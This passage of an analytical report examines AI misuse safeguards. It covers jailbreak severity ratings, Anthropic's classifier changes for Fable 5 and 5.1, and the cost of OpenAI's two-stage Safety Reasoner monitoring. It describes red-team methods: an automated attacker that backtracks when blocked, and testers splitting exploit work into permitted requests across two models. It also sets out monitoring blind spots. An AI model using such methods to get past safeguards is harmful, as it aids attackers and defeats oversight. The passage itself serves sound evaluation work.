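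Capability gain limits how far the other scores, including breadth, can move the final rating, which runs from low to critical. A jailbreak that works on everything but provides only what attackers can already get would rate near the bottom. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score 0 for capability gain, so its breadth would hardly affect the rating. If someone showed that the same prompts also revealed flaws that only Fable 5 could find, its scores for capability gain and breadth might both rise.

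Ratings change over time because capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would now rate zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. The severity ratings of a company's jailbreaks could therefore fall each year without any improvement in its safeguards.

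The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### Fewer fallbacks in August and September

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable 5. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than students and patients.

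Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version on 1 September, defines the 85% more narrowly, as the reduction in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Total fallbacks may therefore have fallen by less than 85%. If 90 of every 100 fallbacks had concerned such questions and 10 had concerned professional research, cutting the first group by 85% would leave 23 or 24 fallbacks, a total reduction of about 76%.

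The September announcement also says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that every user may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source code.

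Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, and 40 of those interventions concerned flaws in source code. Permitting that work would remove 40 interventions without making the classifier more accurate. To reach a 60% reduction, the classifier would then have to avoid only 20 of the remaining 60. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the actual reduction came from the rule change and how much from a more accurate classifier, although the system card reports fewer blocks on purely defensive coding, which the rules already permitted.

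Anthropic doesn't specify in its account whether the Amazon researchers were working from source code in June. If they were, then under the new rule most of what they obtained by a bypass was available to any user in September, and only the exploit code would still count as a failure.

Fable 5.1's safeguards remain more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic keeps a wide safety margin for the more capable model. They seem to have lost little robustness compared with Fable 5's. In an internal test, Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls per task and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. The security company Gray Swan's own automated attacker obtained useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

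In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI points out that comparing a model with its predecessor can show that safeguards improved, but not whether they are secure by a common standard or better than a competitor's. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines the basic parts of known jailbreaks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to models from different developers.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitoring

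OpenAI has published a figure for what such monitoring costs in use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a system that forms part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. In subjects such as biology and self-harm, it works as a cascade:

1. Small, fast classifiers pick out any content that might belong to the subject. They are set to miss as little as possible.
2. A reasoning model called Safety Reasoner reads the selected content together with OpenAI's written policy, works out which category it belongs to, and so determines how the product should respond.

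In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. If everything else went to the models being protected, that is an overhead of

$$\frac{0.16}{1 - 0.16} \approx 19\%.$$

Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for its probe-based cascade is far lower, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's is a maximum across launches, and its safety reasoning also checks images and video. OpenAI says it often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks, so a figure from launch time probably overstates the later overhead.

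The extra computation makes the policy easier to change. Safety Reasoner reads the policy each time it runs, so OpenAI can change the rules without retraining the model. Anthropic took several weeks to revise its biology classifier, but it presumably spent much of that time writing the rules and consulting experts, which a reasoning model would also require. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model reasoning from the policy.

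To limit delays, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user continues using the product. The user may therefore read part of a harmful answer before the system intervenes.

### Misuse that leaves no trace in the figures

A company can count the requests its classifiers flag, but a harmful request they miss looks like any other, so a fall in flags is hard to interpret. Suppose a service receives 12 harmful requests a week, and its classifier flags 1,000 requests, including 10 of the harmful ones. After an update, it flags 400, including 7 of the harmful ones. Flags have fallen by 60% and users are happier, but the classifier now misses 5 harmful requests a week instead of 2, and the company can't tell this from the number of flags.

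Anthropic says it checked that the August classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use biology research. This is some evidence against large failures, but it doesn't show how often the classifier misses harmful requests. A more informative test would run the old classifier alongside the new one, without acting on its flags. Experts could then review a sample of the requests that only the old one flags and estimate how many harmful requests the update newly lets through. This test would not detect harmful requests that both versions miss.

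Samples drawn from real traffic can have the same blind spot. For one test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic took requests about finding vulnerabilities from traffic its monitoring probes had flagged, then had a language model grade them. A request disguised well enough to fool the probes could not have entered the sample.

Split tasks are even harder to find in such records. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers divided the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explanations of a type of flaw or small general-purpose tools, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Four of the ten ended in a working exploit, and each time a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1,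 which may be true of these publicly documented flaws.

If a criminal split a task between two models in the same way, Anthropic's records would show only permitted requests, and the second model might belong to another company. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Some business customers objected, and those eligible for a planned replacement system can use Fable 5.1 with no retention until that system is ready. Anthropic will have no stored conversations from those customers to search for split tasks that its classifiers missed.
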